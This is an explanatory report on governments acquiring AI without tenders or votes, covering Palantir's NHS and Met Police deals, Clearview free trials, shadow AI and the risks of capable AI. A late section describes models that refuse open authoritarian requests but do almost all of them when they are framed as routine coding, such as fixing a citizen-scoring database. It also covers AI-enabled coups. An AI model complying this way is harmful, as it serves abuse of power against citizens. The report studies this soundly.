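The platform is also less of an AI system than the New Orleans software. Hospitals mainly use it to see waiting lists, beds and operating schedules in one place. It matters here because it would be the natural place to add AI later, and because the NHS became a reference for Palantir's next big British customer.

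### What could Parliament do about it?

The contract committed the NHS to only three years, until March 2027. After that the government could extend it by two years and then twice by one year. It was up to ministers whether to extend it, so MPs who wanted to end the contract had to persuade them.

Sixty MPs signed a motion in February 2026 condemning the lack of public scrutiny of the award (UK Parliament's *Palantir and the NHS* (2026)). Another MP asked which contracts the government had given Palantir without open competition since July 2024. The minister replied almost four weeks later by pointing to two websites where the government posts contract notices (Parallel Parliament's *Palantir* (2026)). In April, Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, opened a debate on the platform, which he described as the result of "a series of mistakes" (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

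Two committees then recommended leaving Palantir's data platform. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the company's growing presence across the public sector an "unacceptable point of weakness", a phrase later quoted in a London Assembly motion. In July the Health and Social Care Committee cited public mistrust, doubts about the platform's effectiveness and the existence of alternatives, according to Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform* (2026).

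A US congressional committee that felt this strongly could try to write a ban into the next spending bill. British committees can call witnesses and embarrass ministers, but they do not control the health department's money. The government has to consider their advice but can reject it.

On November 16, 2026, UK health minister James Frith told MPs that the government would extend Palantir's NHS contract to March 2029. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and promised a new tender in the second half of 2027 (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). The government said it needed the extra time to protect continuity of care, according to *Palantir and the NHS*, a page by the campaign group EveryDoctor.

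Foxglove had already disputed that reason. A government review had reportedly found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months. Writing for Foxglove, Hegarty (2026) replied in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract* that the NHS would not need to move that quickly, because if it ended the contract, Palantir would have to provide up to 24 months of support during the switch to a replacement.

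If Hegarty's reading of the contract is right, the NHS could have kept the software running until about 2029 with or without the extension. The difference would be in bargaining power, because a supplier with an extension is still building up its business with the customer rather than helping it leave after the contract has ended. Palantir welcomed the extension and said it would invest more in Britain.

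The government's timetable also explains why the committees had so little chance. Frith expects the new tender to take 18 months, so NHS England would have had to start looking in about September 2025 to have a replacement under contract by March 2027. The first of the two committees did not report until June 2026. Ministers formally had until December 2026 to give notice, but by the summer it was too late to run a full competition before the first term ended.

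The new end date looks likely to leave just as little time. An 18-month tender that starts in July 2027 will finish in January 2029, two months before the extension runs out. One that starts in December 2027 will finish in June 2029, three months after. In 2023 NHS England allowed a year for the transition to a new platform, even though its old supplier won. Ministers may therefore have the same argument for continuity in 2029. They could extend the contract again, which its terms would allow until 2031, or use the exit support that Hegarty describes.

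NHS England says it has protected itself against lock-in. It can export its data at any time, it owns the products it has built or commissioned, and its own staff develop many of the national tools. Patient records stay in the hospitals' existing systems. These safeguards should make leaving possible, but Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry itself, so the NHS would have to rebuild or adapt whatever it runs on Foundry and retrain the people who use it.

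How much the NHS would lose by leaving the platform depends on how well it works. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, reports that critics are concerned about the strength of the evidence. NHS England points to a "Green" rating from the government's project assessors in July 2025, which only 14 percent of major programs received. The rating shows that the program was on schedule, but not that patients were treated sooner. Imperial College London is leading an independent review, but its final report is due in 2029, after the new tender has begun.

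Without pressure from the committees, ministers might have extended the contract without planning to replace it. Frith accepted the committees' point about "over-dependence" and said the tender would favor open standards and leave more room for British technology. But he did not say whether Palantir could bid again.

### The police pilot that cost £489,999

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) needs permission from the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime to spend more than £500,000. Stotles' *Unified Data Platform Phase 1*, a copy of the contract notice, lists a price of £489,999 for the Met's pilot with Palantir, just under that limit.

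The pilot combined records that the Met already held on its officers and staff, in order to find misconduct. In *Unified Operational Analytics Procurement*, an open letter to the deputy mayor for policing, the Met's deputy commissioner explains that earlier attempts to join up these records had failed (Jukes, 2026). Three organizations, including NHS England, had strongly recommended Palantir to the Met. The Met ordered the software through G-Cloud, the same catalog that health officials had used in 2020.

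A price just under a limit is a reason to look for evasion, but it doesn't prove evasion by itself. The later price of the same service makes the pilot's price worth a closer look. In the summer of 2026 the Met arranged to keep the pilot's software for another 12 months under a contract worth £1,959,996, according to Stotles' *Culture, Standards & Integrity Ecosystem (CSIE) Capability*. That is exactly four times the pilot's price of £489,999, which would have paid for three months at the same monthly rate.

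The pilot ran for six months because the Met extended it after the first three. Six months at the later rate would have cost about £980,000, almost twice the limit. Either Palantir charged half as much during the pilot, or the £489,999 covered only one of the two periods. Jukes writes that the extension complied with the approval rules but does not give a price for either period. If Palantir offered a discount, the Met also avoided needing approval from the mayor's office.

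Jukes called the results "game changing". The software found about 7,000 anomalies in the Met's systems that might indicate errors or manipulation, and it helped uncover cases of fraud, sexual misconduct and undisclosed relationships. The letter does not include how many anomalies turned out to be wrongdoing or how many officers were wrongly suspected. The Met had extended the pilot partly to evaluate it, and an evaluation should include both figures.

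### How the mayor's office stopped the £50 million contract

The Met wanted to move from checking its own staff to using Palantir's AI in criminal investigations. The contract would have cost £25.3 million in the first year, with an option for a second at £24.8 million, according to Local Government Lawyer.

The Met estimated that the software would save £75.5 million over two years, about £25 million more than the contract would cost. It expected one person to be able to search 50 intelligence reports for about 50 named people in an hour, a task that took ten staff around eight hours. Analyzing a seized phone would take two hours instead of 48. These forecasts came from the organization that wanted the software, but it did have a reason to look for savings. The Met was short of money and had agreed with the mayor's office to use technology to avoid cutting frontline services.

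The two sides disagree about what happened next. On March 31 the Met's executive committee backed the plan, with a representative of the mayor's office present. To save time, it decided to choose a supplier while seeking approval from the mayor's office. By April 10 it had conditionally chosen Palantir, and that day the mayor's representative objected to the pace. Over the following weeks the mayor's office sent the Met 49 questions, and officials from NHS England and another police force described their experience with Palantir.

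On May 21 deputy mayor Kaya Comer-Schwartz refused to approve the contract and accused the Met of a "clear and serious breach" of the required procedure. Mayor Sadiq Khan told the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinizes the mayor, that the Met should have submitted its procurement strategy before seeking approval for the contract (Hackney Citizen's *City Hall scraps Met Police deal with Palantir* (2026)). Local Government Lawyer reported that a spokesperson for Khan also said the Met had engaged with only one potential supplier.

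Jukes rejected the accusation. The Met had bought from a government list of suppliers that had already competed for their places, and a search of that list had found only one service that met its needs. The mayor's representative had not objected on March 31. Jukes also pointed out that the rule was internal, so the Met had not broken any law.

Both accounts could be largely true. The Met wanted fast delivery, engineers based in Britain and secure British data centers, and Jukes conceded that few companies could offer all three. A buyer with requirements like these may find only one match without favoring anyone. Someone other than the buyer can review the strategy and ask whether the requirements are too narrow, but the mayor's office says it never got to approve one. By the time the office was considering the deal, the Met had a preferred supplier, a price and a budget that relied on the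 savings.

Jukes wrote that the refusal would force the Met to make about 500 job cuts in frontline services instead of in its back offices. *Police and Crime Committee* (2026), an AI-written summary by Open Council Network, reports that the mayor's office had not yet received detailed information about those effects when an Assembly committee questioned Comer-Schwartz in June. It is partly a matter of judgment whether to blame the cuts on the refusal or on the Met's decision to count on savings from an unapproved contract.

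Khan's spokesperson had also questioned whether Palantir fitted "London's values". Palantir sued, arguing that its values and ethics were an unlawful reason to refuse it a contract. A judge set the trial for January 2027 (Reuters (2026), in *Palantir says UK police contract wrongly blocked over perceived ‘values’*), but the two sides settled in October and withdrew their allegations. The mayor's office insisted that it had acted on governance, affordability and value for money, and confirmed that Palantir could compete for the new contract (Koopman (2026), in *Khan climbdown*).

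A legislator can vote against funding a system because of who makes it without having to defend that reason in court, but an official who turns down a contract under purchasing rules may have to. In the lawsuit, the mayor's office had a strong case on procedure, but its remarks about values gave Palantir something to challenge.

### Why was the mayor's office more effective than Parliament?

The Metropolitan Police needed approval from the mayor's office before they could sign. That put the burden on the police, who asked twice in May when they would get a decision and had to wait. In Los Angeles, the burden fell on the council members who opposed the free pilot. MPs were in a weaker position than either group, because no number of them could block the NHS extension without challenging the government itself.

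| Who | Power over the contract | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | Approves the health budget in large blocks | No vote on the contract |
| Two Commons committees | Recommend | Ministers extended the contract but promised a new tender |
| Mayor's office | Must approve police spending above £500,000 | Stopped the £50 million contract |
| London Assembly | Questions the mayor and deputy mayor | Held hearings but had no vote |

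The check in London came from Khan, who is elected but belongs to the executive. The Assembly had no more power over the police contract than the Commons committees had over the NHS one, so a mayor who liked Palantir could have signed the contract over the Assembly's objections. The case is therefore good evidence for requiring approval in advance, but weaker evidence for requiring that approval to come from a legislature.

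That distinction matters more in a parliamentary system than in Washington. If the Commons voted on each large technology contract, a government with a majority might rarely lose, but ministers would have to explain the price, the alternatives and how they could end the contract before they signed it. In the NHS case, MPs could have asked in 2020 when the "full procurement" would take place, and asked again that December, when a £23 million contract was signed instead.

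The £500,000 limit has its own weakness, since it let the Met start the pilot without asking the mayor's office. Jukes wants the rule reviewed because it slows down reform, and £500,000 is only about 0.0125% of the Met's budget. Raising the limit would give the mayor's office more time for the largest contracts, but it would also allow longer and more expensive pilots, and the pilot made this contract hard to refuse. Comer-Schwartz told the Assembly committee that the mayor's office was comfortable with the current rules, according to the Open Council Network summary. A limit based on what a system does, as well as its price, would have covered a pilot that analyzes the private relationships of thousands of employees.

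In June 2026 the mayor's office let the Met keep using the pilot software for a year while it ran a proper competition, according to Police Professional's *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot* (2026). The Met placed the £1.96 million order for the extension directly with Palantir, using the same supplier list as for the blocked contract. The decision was reasonable, because switching the software off would have interrupted misconduct investigations. But NHS England did the same in 2023, keeping its existing supplier to support a competition that the supplier went on to win.

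Jukes had hoped to complete the new purchase within three months, but in September the Met was only beginning to consult the market and expected to work on its procurement strategy through early 2027 (Find Tender's *Unified Operational Analytics*). Suppliers now have a real chance to bid, which they did not have in April, but Palantir will enter the competition with more than a year of experience inside the Met's systems.

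## How common is acquisition outside the normal process?

Nobody knows how often governments acquire AI without a tender or a legislative vote. London's police and NHS England published notices for several of their Palantir contracts, so outsiders could see how small deals grew, but a free account or a donated camera may leave no public record. The best evidence comes from interviews with officials, a leak of one company's user data and a survey of professionals.

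### How seven US cities get AI

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They asked each employee to walk through a typical AI purchase and to say whether the city got AI in other ways, such as research partnerships, donations or free tools. They also read the procurement handbooks and AI policies they could obtain.

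Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities get most of their AI without a full tender. The routes they use instead skip some or all of the steps at which staff can ask how a system works, such as scoring bids, watching demonstrations and negotiating the contract.

| Route | How it works | What it usually skips |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing card | An employee buys a cheap subscription with a government card | The tender, contract negotiation and often any review by specialists |
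| Free tool | An employee signs up online and accepts the supplier's standard terms | The same checks, and the city may not know about the tool |
| Donation | A company, foundation or university provides the system | The tender and, in some cities, any review |
| Borrowed contract | The city adopts a contract that another government negotiated | The city's own tender and often the chance to add terms about AI |

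A procurement director said that cities set price limits to "triage risk", treating the most expensive projects as the riskiest. That works badly for AI, because even a cheap tool can handle sensitive data. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5. An IT leader recalled an employee who used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its supplier.

Cities differ in how many acquisitions they catch. One city sent everything a company supplied, even donations, through a central review. In another, the IT department often learned of small purchases only after they were made. One employee believed their city had never bought AI, while colleagues there said it had.

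A city can also get AI when a supplier adds it to software the city already uses. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Others struggled to turn off AI features in essential software.

The claim about "most" AI is a judgment based on these interviews, not a count of how every AI system in each city was acquired. The researchers began with contacts in four cities, who introduced them to people in three more. Ten of the 19 employees worked in cities with more than 500,000 residents. Smaller governments may have fewer staff to review purchases but also fewer employees experimenting with AI, so it is hard to guess how including them would change the result. The researchers also defined AI broadly enough to include ChatGPT. If most of the acquisitions were chatbot subscriptions, the finding is weak evidence of how cities get license plate readers.

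The Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* draws on conversations with more than fifty practitioners and experts in the United States, Europe and beyond. They reported that agencies get AI through free pilots, grants, academic partnerships and features built into existing tools. They also described an opposite trend, in which central agencies negotiate AI licenses for a whole government. These deals, such as OneGov's, are at least easy to count.

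### What procurement checklists miss

Some governments require an agency to complete a checklist about an AI system's data, accuracy and risks before acquiring it. In *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) studied Canada's version and a World Economic Forum guide, and spoke with officials who had seen such checklists used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They found several ways for AI to bypass the checklists.

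Some AI purchases can skip the full procurement process because their price is low. One city hired a company to study parking in a neighborhood with a history of heavy policing. The company recorded the area with cameras and analyzed the footage with AI. Because the study covered a single square, it cost too little to require the full process.

An agency may also buy AI without realizing it. One official described software for managing welfare cases that used AI to decide which claims caseworkers saw first. The agency had not expected the product to contain AI, so nobody started the AI review, even though the order of cases could affect people's claims.

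Systems that a government builds itself do not go through procurement. A government attorney said this was a significant obstacle to using the checklist in Brazil, where the government develops most of its AI in-house. These systems are not partnerships with a company, but any attempt to measure government use of AI by studying contracts would miss them.

Some agencies did not know that the checklists existed. Others did not know whether their system was risky enough to need one, which was the question one procurement office heard most often. The expert offices that helped agencies with these reviews handled only a few AI purchases a year. Either agencies were acquiring little AI at the time, or most of it never reached those offices. Zick and colleagues do not say how many officials they spoke to and offer about one example of each loophole, so their study is better evidence of how agencies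 acquire AI without review than of how often they do.

### Clearview AI's free trials

Leaked data from Clearview AI comes closer to a count, though only for one company. Clearview's software compares a photograph of a face with billions of images that the company copied from social media and other websites. Between summer 2019 and February 2020, any police officer could sign up for a free trial, and the company encouraged officers to test the software on friends and family.

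In April 2021, BuzzFeed News published an analysis of data from a confidential source, covering searches from 2018 to February 2020. The data listed 1,803 publicly funded US agencies where at least one person had run a search. In total, more than 7,000 people had run almost 340,000 searches. The list included schools, federal agencies and state attorneys general as well as police. The United States has roughly 18,000 state and local police agencies, so at most about one in ten was on the list.

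BuzzFeed News reporters contacted all 1,803 listed agencies, and 337 confirmed that employees had tested or used Clearview, 210 denied it and 1,159 did not answer. *Your Local Police Department Might Have Used This Facial Recognition Tool* acknowledges that a listing is weak evidence by itself, because some searches were only tests and the reporters could not confirm every agency's use. Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed the data. Its lawyer had complained in 2020 of "numerous inaccuracies" in similar records, but the company also admitted that an intruder had obtained its customer list.

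BuzzFeed News did not publish how many of these 1,803 agencies used free trials. Its earlier report, from February 2020, covered 2,228 organizations in 27 countries, including more than 200 companies. BuzzFeed News wrote that a majority were using free trials, most of which lasted 30 days.

It is also unclear how many agency leaders did not know about the searches. Officials at 34 public bodies said they had found employees using Clearview without approval. In another count, which may overlap with the first, 69 bodies denied any use and then found it when they checked again. If all 69 are among the 337 that confirmed use, about one in five of those agencies had not known at first. The share could be higher or lower among the agencies that never replied.

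A police captain in Chula Vista, California, insisted that officers could not sign up for such a tool on their own, then found that a few had used a free trial to investigate threats against schools. "Absent of your inquiry, we never would have known about it," he told BuzzFeed News. In Tacoma, Washington, one officer ran nearly 800 searches during a yearlong trial.

Some of this use broke local rules, and some was not addressed by them. The council in Alameda, California, banned facial recognition in December 2019, but police there kept using Clearview until at least February 2020. Months before the ban, an officer had warned a Clearview founder that the department faced "an uphill battle" to get a paid contract approved. New York's police ran more than 11,000 searches, the most of any agency, under rules that neither authorized nor prohibited services like Clearview.

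Other agencies used their trials of Clearview's software to decide whether to buy it. In Leawood, Kansas, two police department employees ran 50 searches before the department decided not to. A count of agencies that tried Clearview therefore overstates how many came to rely on it.

Clearview tightened the rules for its trials after March 2020, requiring officers to get a superior's approval and each agency to appoint someone to monitor use. A year later, the company stated on its website that officers had to enter a case number before each search. The 2021 figures therefore reflect how one company used to recruit customers, and they are a poor guide to how many agencies use Clearview without approval today.

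Clearview still works with the government. Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the Bureau of Indian Affairs, a federal agency, was using Clearview's software months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person cases without competitive bidding. The earlier use may have been under a trial or an existing contract. Kimery (2026) also reports in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* that Clearview has built a prototype that could follow a face search with automated research into the person's background and associates. If Clearview released it, an officer with an unapproved account could learn far more about someone than in 2019.

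### What does the 27 percent figure measure?

"Shadow AI" refers to AI tools that employees use without their organization's approval. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports that 27 percent of government professionals say they use such tools, compared with 34 percent of professionals in all sectors. Butler attributes the use mainly to slow approvals and easy access to free tools, rather than to a wish to get around the rules.

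Both figures come from Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026), which surveyed 1,816 people in 62 countries. The respondents worked in fields such as law, tax, audit and compliance, so the survey was not designed to represent police officers or welfare caseworkers. The online report does not give the number who worked in government. If 200 did, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, even with random sampling. Thomson Reuters also sells approved AI tools to these professions, which gives it a commercial reason to draw attention to unapproved ones.

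The bigger problem is that the survey counts people rather than acquisitions. The 27 percent includes a government lawyer who pastes a memo into a personal chatbot account, even though the agency has acquired nothing. It leaves out an officer who uses free license plate readers that the police chief accepted, because the department approved them. The share of government AI acquired without a vote could be much higher or lower than 27 percent.

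### How the known cases came to light

The documented cases are not a random sample. Reporters uncovered both New Orleans systems and the Royal Free's agreement, a lawsuit led to the discovery of Seattle's police drone, and a leak exposed the Clearview trials. Reporters and campaigners look hardest at police surveillance, and they find more in places with strong public-records laws. Less controversial acquisitions, such as a parks department's free trial of a scheduling tool, are unlikely to make the news.

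Suppose agencies made 1,000 free acquisitions, ten of which caused serious harm, and reporters uncovered five of the harmful ones and ten of the others. The public would know about only 15 of the 1,000 acquisitions, and a third of those 15 would be harmful, compared with 1 percent of all acquisitions. Known cases can therefore make the practice look rarer and more harmful than it is. But they could also understate the harm, because people who do not know a system exists, like the defense lawyers in New Orleans, cannot complain about it.

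### A missing tender and a missing vote

Even a complete count of acquisitions made without a tender would not show how many avoided a legislative vote, because legislatures vote on some gifts and never vote on some tendered purchases.

| | An elected body voted on the deal | No elected body voted on the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | A $150,000 software license in a city with a $100,000 threshold | The NHS's Federated Data Platform |
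| No tender | The plate readers a charity gave the LAPD in January 2026 | Palantir's software in New Orleans |

Johnson and colleagues found that some cities require the council to approve every procurement contract, while others can make purchases without going to the council. A hypothetical city uses 40 AI tools. It got ten through tenders and eight through contracts borrowed from other governments. The other 22 were free, donated or bought with a purchasing card, and never went to the council. The city therefore acquired 30 of the 40 tools (75 percent) without a tender. It acquired 22 (55 percent) without a council vote if the council votes on every contract, and all 40 if the council votes on none.

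Either percentage would count an employee's writing assistant the same as a facial recognition system. Interpreting it would also require a comparison with ordinary software, since councils rarely vote on cheap subscriptions of any kind. If a city also acquired 55 percent of its other software without a vote, its AI would be no more likely than that software to bypass the council.

### What data would give a rate?

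Registers of government contracts mostly record purchases, and no public register lists free acquisitions across governments. To estimate how often agencies acquire AI outside the normal process, researchers would need a random sample of agencies, including small ones, and a list of every AI system each agency uses. They could build the list from contracts, gift records, network logs and a confidential survey of staff. For each system, they would record its price, what the agency uses it for, who approved it, and whether an elected body voted on it or at least knew about it in advance.

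A random sample of 400 agencies could be used to estimate, to within about five percentage points, what share of agencies had acquired a surveillance system without a vote. The sample would have to include unwilling agencies, because those with something to hide may be the most likely to refuse. A legislature's auditor would be better placed to do this than a university because auditors can often demand records.

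Suppliers have some of the most useful data. Clearview's logs recorded searches that dozens of agencies did not know about. An auditor could ask each AI company how many active accounts use an agency's email addresses, then compare that number with the agency's own list. This comparison would still miss employees who sign up with personal addresses, and systems like Project NOLA's, where a private operator runs the searches.

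## How serious is the loss of democratic control, and does more capable AI make it worse?

How much a missing vote matters depends on what the AI is used for, so even a complete count of systems acquired without one would not show how serious the loss is. Residents lose little if a council never debates a program that schedules park maintenance, but they may lose a good deal if the program picks out suspects, because police can detain people based on the results.

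Critics give four main reasons to think the loss is serious and will grow as AI improves. The table separates what has already happened, mostly with surveillance and office tools, from predictions about AI that could do the work of whole departments.

| Argument | What current cases show | What critics infer about more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| High costs limit how many people a state can watch | Tracking and searching have become much cheaper | Software could review records on almost everyone |
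| Officials can refuse, leak or quit | AI has replaced few officials so far | Leaders could act without people who might object |
| Updates change a product after approval | French police software gained facial recognition that the ministry had not requested | An update could let an office tool do whole jobs |
| Governments depend on a few suppliers | The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over limits that Congress had not set | A company with a clear technical lead could dictate terms |

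### The price of watching someone

When a legislature sets a police budget, it also limits how many people the police can follow, intentionally or not. The Supreme Court considered that limit in *United States v. Jones* (2012), after investigators tracked a suspect's car for 28 days with a GPS device. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks used to take a large team, so police did it only in unusually important cases.

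In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated the costs behind Alito's point. They put an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour. Following a car covertly took about five cars with an agent in each, which cost $275 an hour including running costs. Tracking a car by GPS for 28 days cost $240, which covered four hours of agents' time to install and remove the device and a monthly fee of about $40.

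The number of people an agency can watch is its budget divided by the cost per person. The table applies that formula to a budget of $1 million.

| Method | Cost per person for 28 days | People watched for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $184,800 | 5 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $70,760 | 14 |
| GPS device | $240 | 4,166 |
| Phone location from the cheapest carrier | $30 | 33,333 |

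Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts treat a new technique as a violation of privacy if it cuts the cost of tracking at least tenfold, a threshold they conceded was somewhat arbitrary. Using a beeper would not count as a violation under this test, since it cost more than a third as much as tracking someone with five cars, but GPS tracking would, since it cost almost 300 times less than the beeper.

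These estimates leave out the cost of equipment and the time someone spends reviewing the results, both of which matter when a private partner supplies AI. Equipment is often what a council votes on, so a gift or loan removes the cost that elected officials were most likely to see. AI then reduces the time needed for review.

Cheaper analysis expands surveillance far more when the data is free. In the earlier example, an analyst needs an hour to review a month of one person's records, which costs $50 at the FBI's rate. Suppose AI can do it for $2. If the agency pays a phone carrier $30 for each person's records, $1 million covers 12,500 people with analysts and 31,250 with AI. If it already has the records, perhaps from donated license plate readers, the same money covers 20,000 people with analysts and 500,000 with AI.

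The $2 is an assumption, but researchers have paid similar prices for a related task. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each user's posts and asked it to find the person on the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and replaced work that could take a human investigator hours. The researchers warn that these users were easier to identify than most because they had not tried to hide.

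At the same rates, an agency that spent $1 million on 500,000 accounts would get about 334,000 correct names and 37,000 wrong ones. If an officer spent an hour checking each name, the checks would cost another $18.6 million. The agency's budget would still limit how carefully it checked results and how many people it could arrest, but would hardly limit how many people it could search.

So far, the evidence that AI has had this effect is thin. London's police expected Palantir's software to cut one search task from about 80 staff hours to one, which would easily meet the tenfold test, but the mayor's office blocked the contract. American courts have not settled whether police need a warrant to run AI on their own camera feeds. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* argues that recent Supreme Court decisions should lead courts to treat this use of AI as a search.

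The cost of surveillance was also a crude check, since it kept police from finding some dangerous people as well as from following harmless ones. Bankston and Soltani accept that more efficient policing is desirable and object only to a sudden increase in police power without new legal limits. A legislature could write better limits than high costs provided, but it would first have to notice that surveillance had become cheaper.

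### Officials who can say no

Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, applied a similar argument to government staff in its 2025 paper *AI-enabled coups*. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI could do enough of their work, a small group could take over a country without them.

The argument also applies to abuses far short of a coup. A president's order passes through many people before it takes effect, and any of them can object. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, point out that US law protects federal employees who refuse to break the law, and that a later administration may prosecute those who obey. Neither incentive applies to AI systems. Agencies would also build these systems to keep secrets, so they would not report abuses to the press, as employees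 did with the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq.

Legislatures partly control this check because they fund the staff. Bankston and Soltani put the cost of an FBI agent at about $131,000 a year, so 1,000 more agents would cost about $131 million a year, and the FBI would have to explain that request to Congress. If AI did the same work under an existing subscription, the FBI might not need to ask Congress for more agents.

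The best recent example of the check comes from South Korea, where several military commanders refused orders after the president declared martial law in 2024. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a follow-up to the coup paper, says their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe. On a smaller scale, the New Orleans police suspended their live facial recognition alerts after a captain raised concerns.

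But staff are an unreliable check. At Abu Ghraib, soldiers carried out the abuse, and others exposed it only afterwards. Many of the officers who tried Clearview's face search did so without their superiors' approval. Officials can also obstruct lawful policies that voters chose, which is hard to defend as democratic control. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that an elected president benefits legitimately when the government carries out instructions faithfully.

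AI companies could train their models to refuse improper orders, and some models already refuse orders that are obviously improper. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) cites tests by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado in which most models refused more than 90 percent of requests that openly violated the laws of war.

Models have more trouble refusing disguised requests. In March 2026 the political scientist Andrew Hall gave five models 138 tasks based on the methods of authoritarian governments. *The Dictatorship Eval* reports that Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request, while Grok went along with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80 percent. When Hall presented similar projects as routine programming jobs, all five models did almost everything he asked, even though the purpose of the code was plain to anyone who read it. ChatGPT, for example, fixed a bug in a database that scored citizens'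 behavior.

A human programmer might fix the same bug without asking what the database was for, but after months in that office they would probably find out, and could then refuse, resign or call a reporter. An AI agent that sees one task at a time has less chance to work out what it is helping to build.

Newer models may do better. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* reports that in a later version of Hall's test, which covered 20 models, Claude Fable 5 refused 91 percent of requests and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none. This wide range also weakens the safeguard, because an agency that dislikes refusals can choose another model. Hall tested only public versions, so the results don't show what a model would do for an official with special access.

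For now, AI has not replaced many of the people who could object. In April 2026 the federal inventory listed 3,611 AI uses, half of them in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. But a use can be as small as a program that summarizes documents. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025) found few successful examples of automation by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Canter's *Automating the Action Officer* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's staff officers still do essentially the same work as they did in 1956.

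Forethought's follow-up partly answers its own warning by suggesting that AI could be easier to audit than people, because it writes out its reasoning and leaves records that other software can search. That would help only if the written reasoning matched what the system did and someone outside the agency could read it. A reader of the coup paper replied that leaders who took the risk seriously might respond by putting their own allies in charge of the AI.

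Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects to the emphasis on concentrated power. His *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* criticizes the document Anthropic uses to shape its model's behavior for neglecting the opposite danger, a state too weak or disorganized to act. A government that can't process claims or investigate crimes also fails the people who elected it.

### Facial recognition that arrived in an update

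When a council approves a product, it usually approves what the product can do at the time. The supplier may later add a new function, and the council's approval still appears to cover it. Nobody has to ask for a vote, because the agency has not bought anything new.

The French national police began buying BriefCam, an Israeli program that searches recorded video, in 2015, and the gendarmerie, France's other national police force, began in 2017. Neither bought it for facial recognition, which the product did not yet have. The company added that function on its own initiative from November 2018, according to *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (Duthe, Girault and colleagues, 2024), an investigation by three government inspectorates.

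A gendarmerie intelligence unit received the facial recognition function in a 2022 update. In February 2023 the head of the national police reminded police units that they could not use facial recognition, but the gendarmerie sent no such reminder. That summer its intelligence unit used the function to look for someone in video from a period of rioting. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, ruled the search illegal in its *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024*. It noted that the function seemed to be on by default, and told the interior ministry to block it and set up an automatic alert in case anyone turned it back on.

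The inspectors learned of only that one use, which did not lead to any suspect. Biometric Update's *Discrepancy in enforcement between biometric data protection in public, private sectors* reports that the two forces had just 57 active BriefCam licenses and that the CNIL found no real-time facial recognition in public places. But the inspectors had to rely on what the units told them, because the software's logs disappeared after 365 days and did not record which functions an officer had used.

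Members of parliament began asking questions after the news site Disclose reported on BriefCam in November 2023. In a written question, one member of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, repeated the allegation that police had used BriefCam's facial recognition since 2015, although the company only added that feature three years later. Another member asked the government how it had deployed the software and when it had involved the CNIL. The members had no list of the product's functions and the dates they appeared, so they had to work from press reports.

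BriefCam changed after its purchase, but it is a weaker example of a product that changed after a vote, because Parliament had never approved the software. The ministry took eight years to settle which legal rules applied to it. Some units had treated their early use as a test, and the CNIL replied that a test needs a privacy assessment as much as full deployment does. This matters when an agency describes a free product as a pilot.

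General-purpose AI could make the problem larger. An update to BriefCam added a single function that was easy to identify and could be switched off. When a company replaces the model behind a chatbot, the new model may be better at hundreds of tasks, including some the company hasn't tested. An agency that approved a tool for drafting letters could find a year later that the tool can also run an investigation. No published case yet shows an agency using a chatbot upgrade in this way, but agencies across the US government already have subscriptions that could deliver such an upgrade.

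### Who decides when a few companies supply the AI?

Only a few companies make the most capable models, and an agency that has built its work around one company's model is slow to switch. The supplier's terms can therefore determine what the agency may do. The legislature is not a party to those terms and may never see them.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the main evidence, and people draw opposite lessons from it. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On that view, a private firm had made a decision that belonged to the government. The Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* raises the opposite concern, that the government can press a company to give up a safeguard that exists only in a private contract.

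Events so far fit the second account better, because the Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI within hours. Companies also have trouble enforcing their terms, because government contracts often forbid them to keep records of how officials use a model, according to Forethought. The dispute moved decisions about surveillance and weapons mainly to the defense secretary and partly to companies.

Companies have more influence through training than through contracts. If a model refuses an official's request, its developer has in effect decided which requests are illegitimate. Hall notes that a model without values of its own would be a tool for whoever controlled it. But Hall also notes that an honest administrator and a repressive one might both ask a model to "optimize citizen engagement scoring," and that voters did not choose the company to tell them apart.

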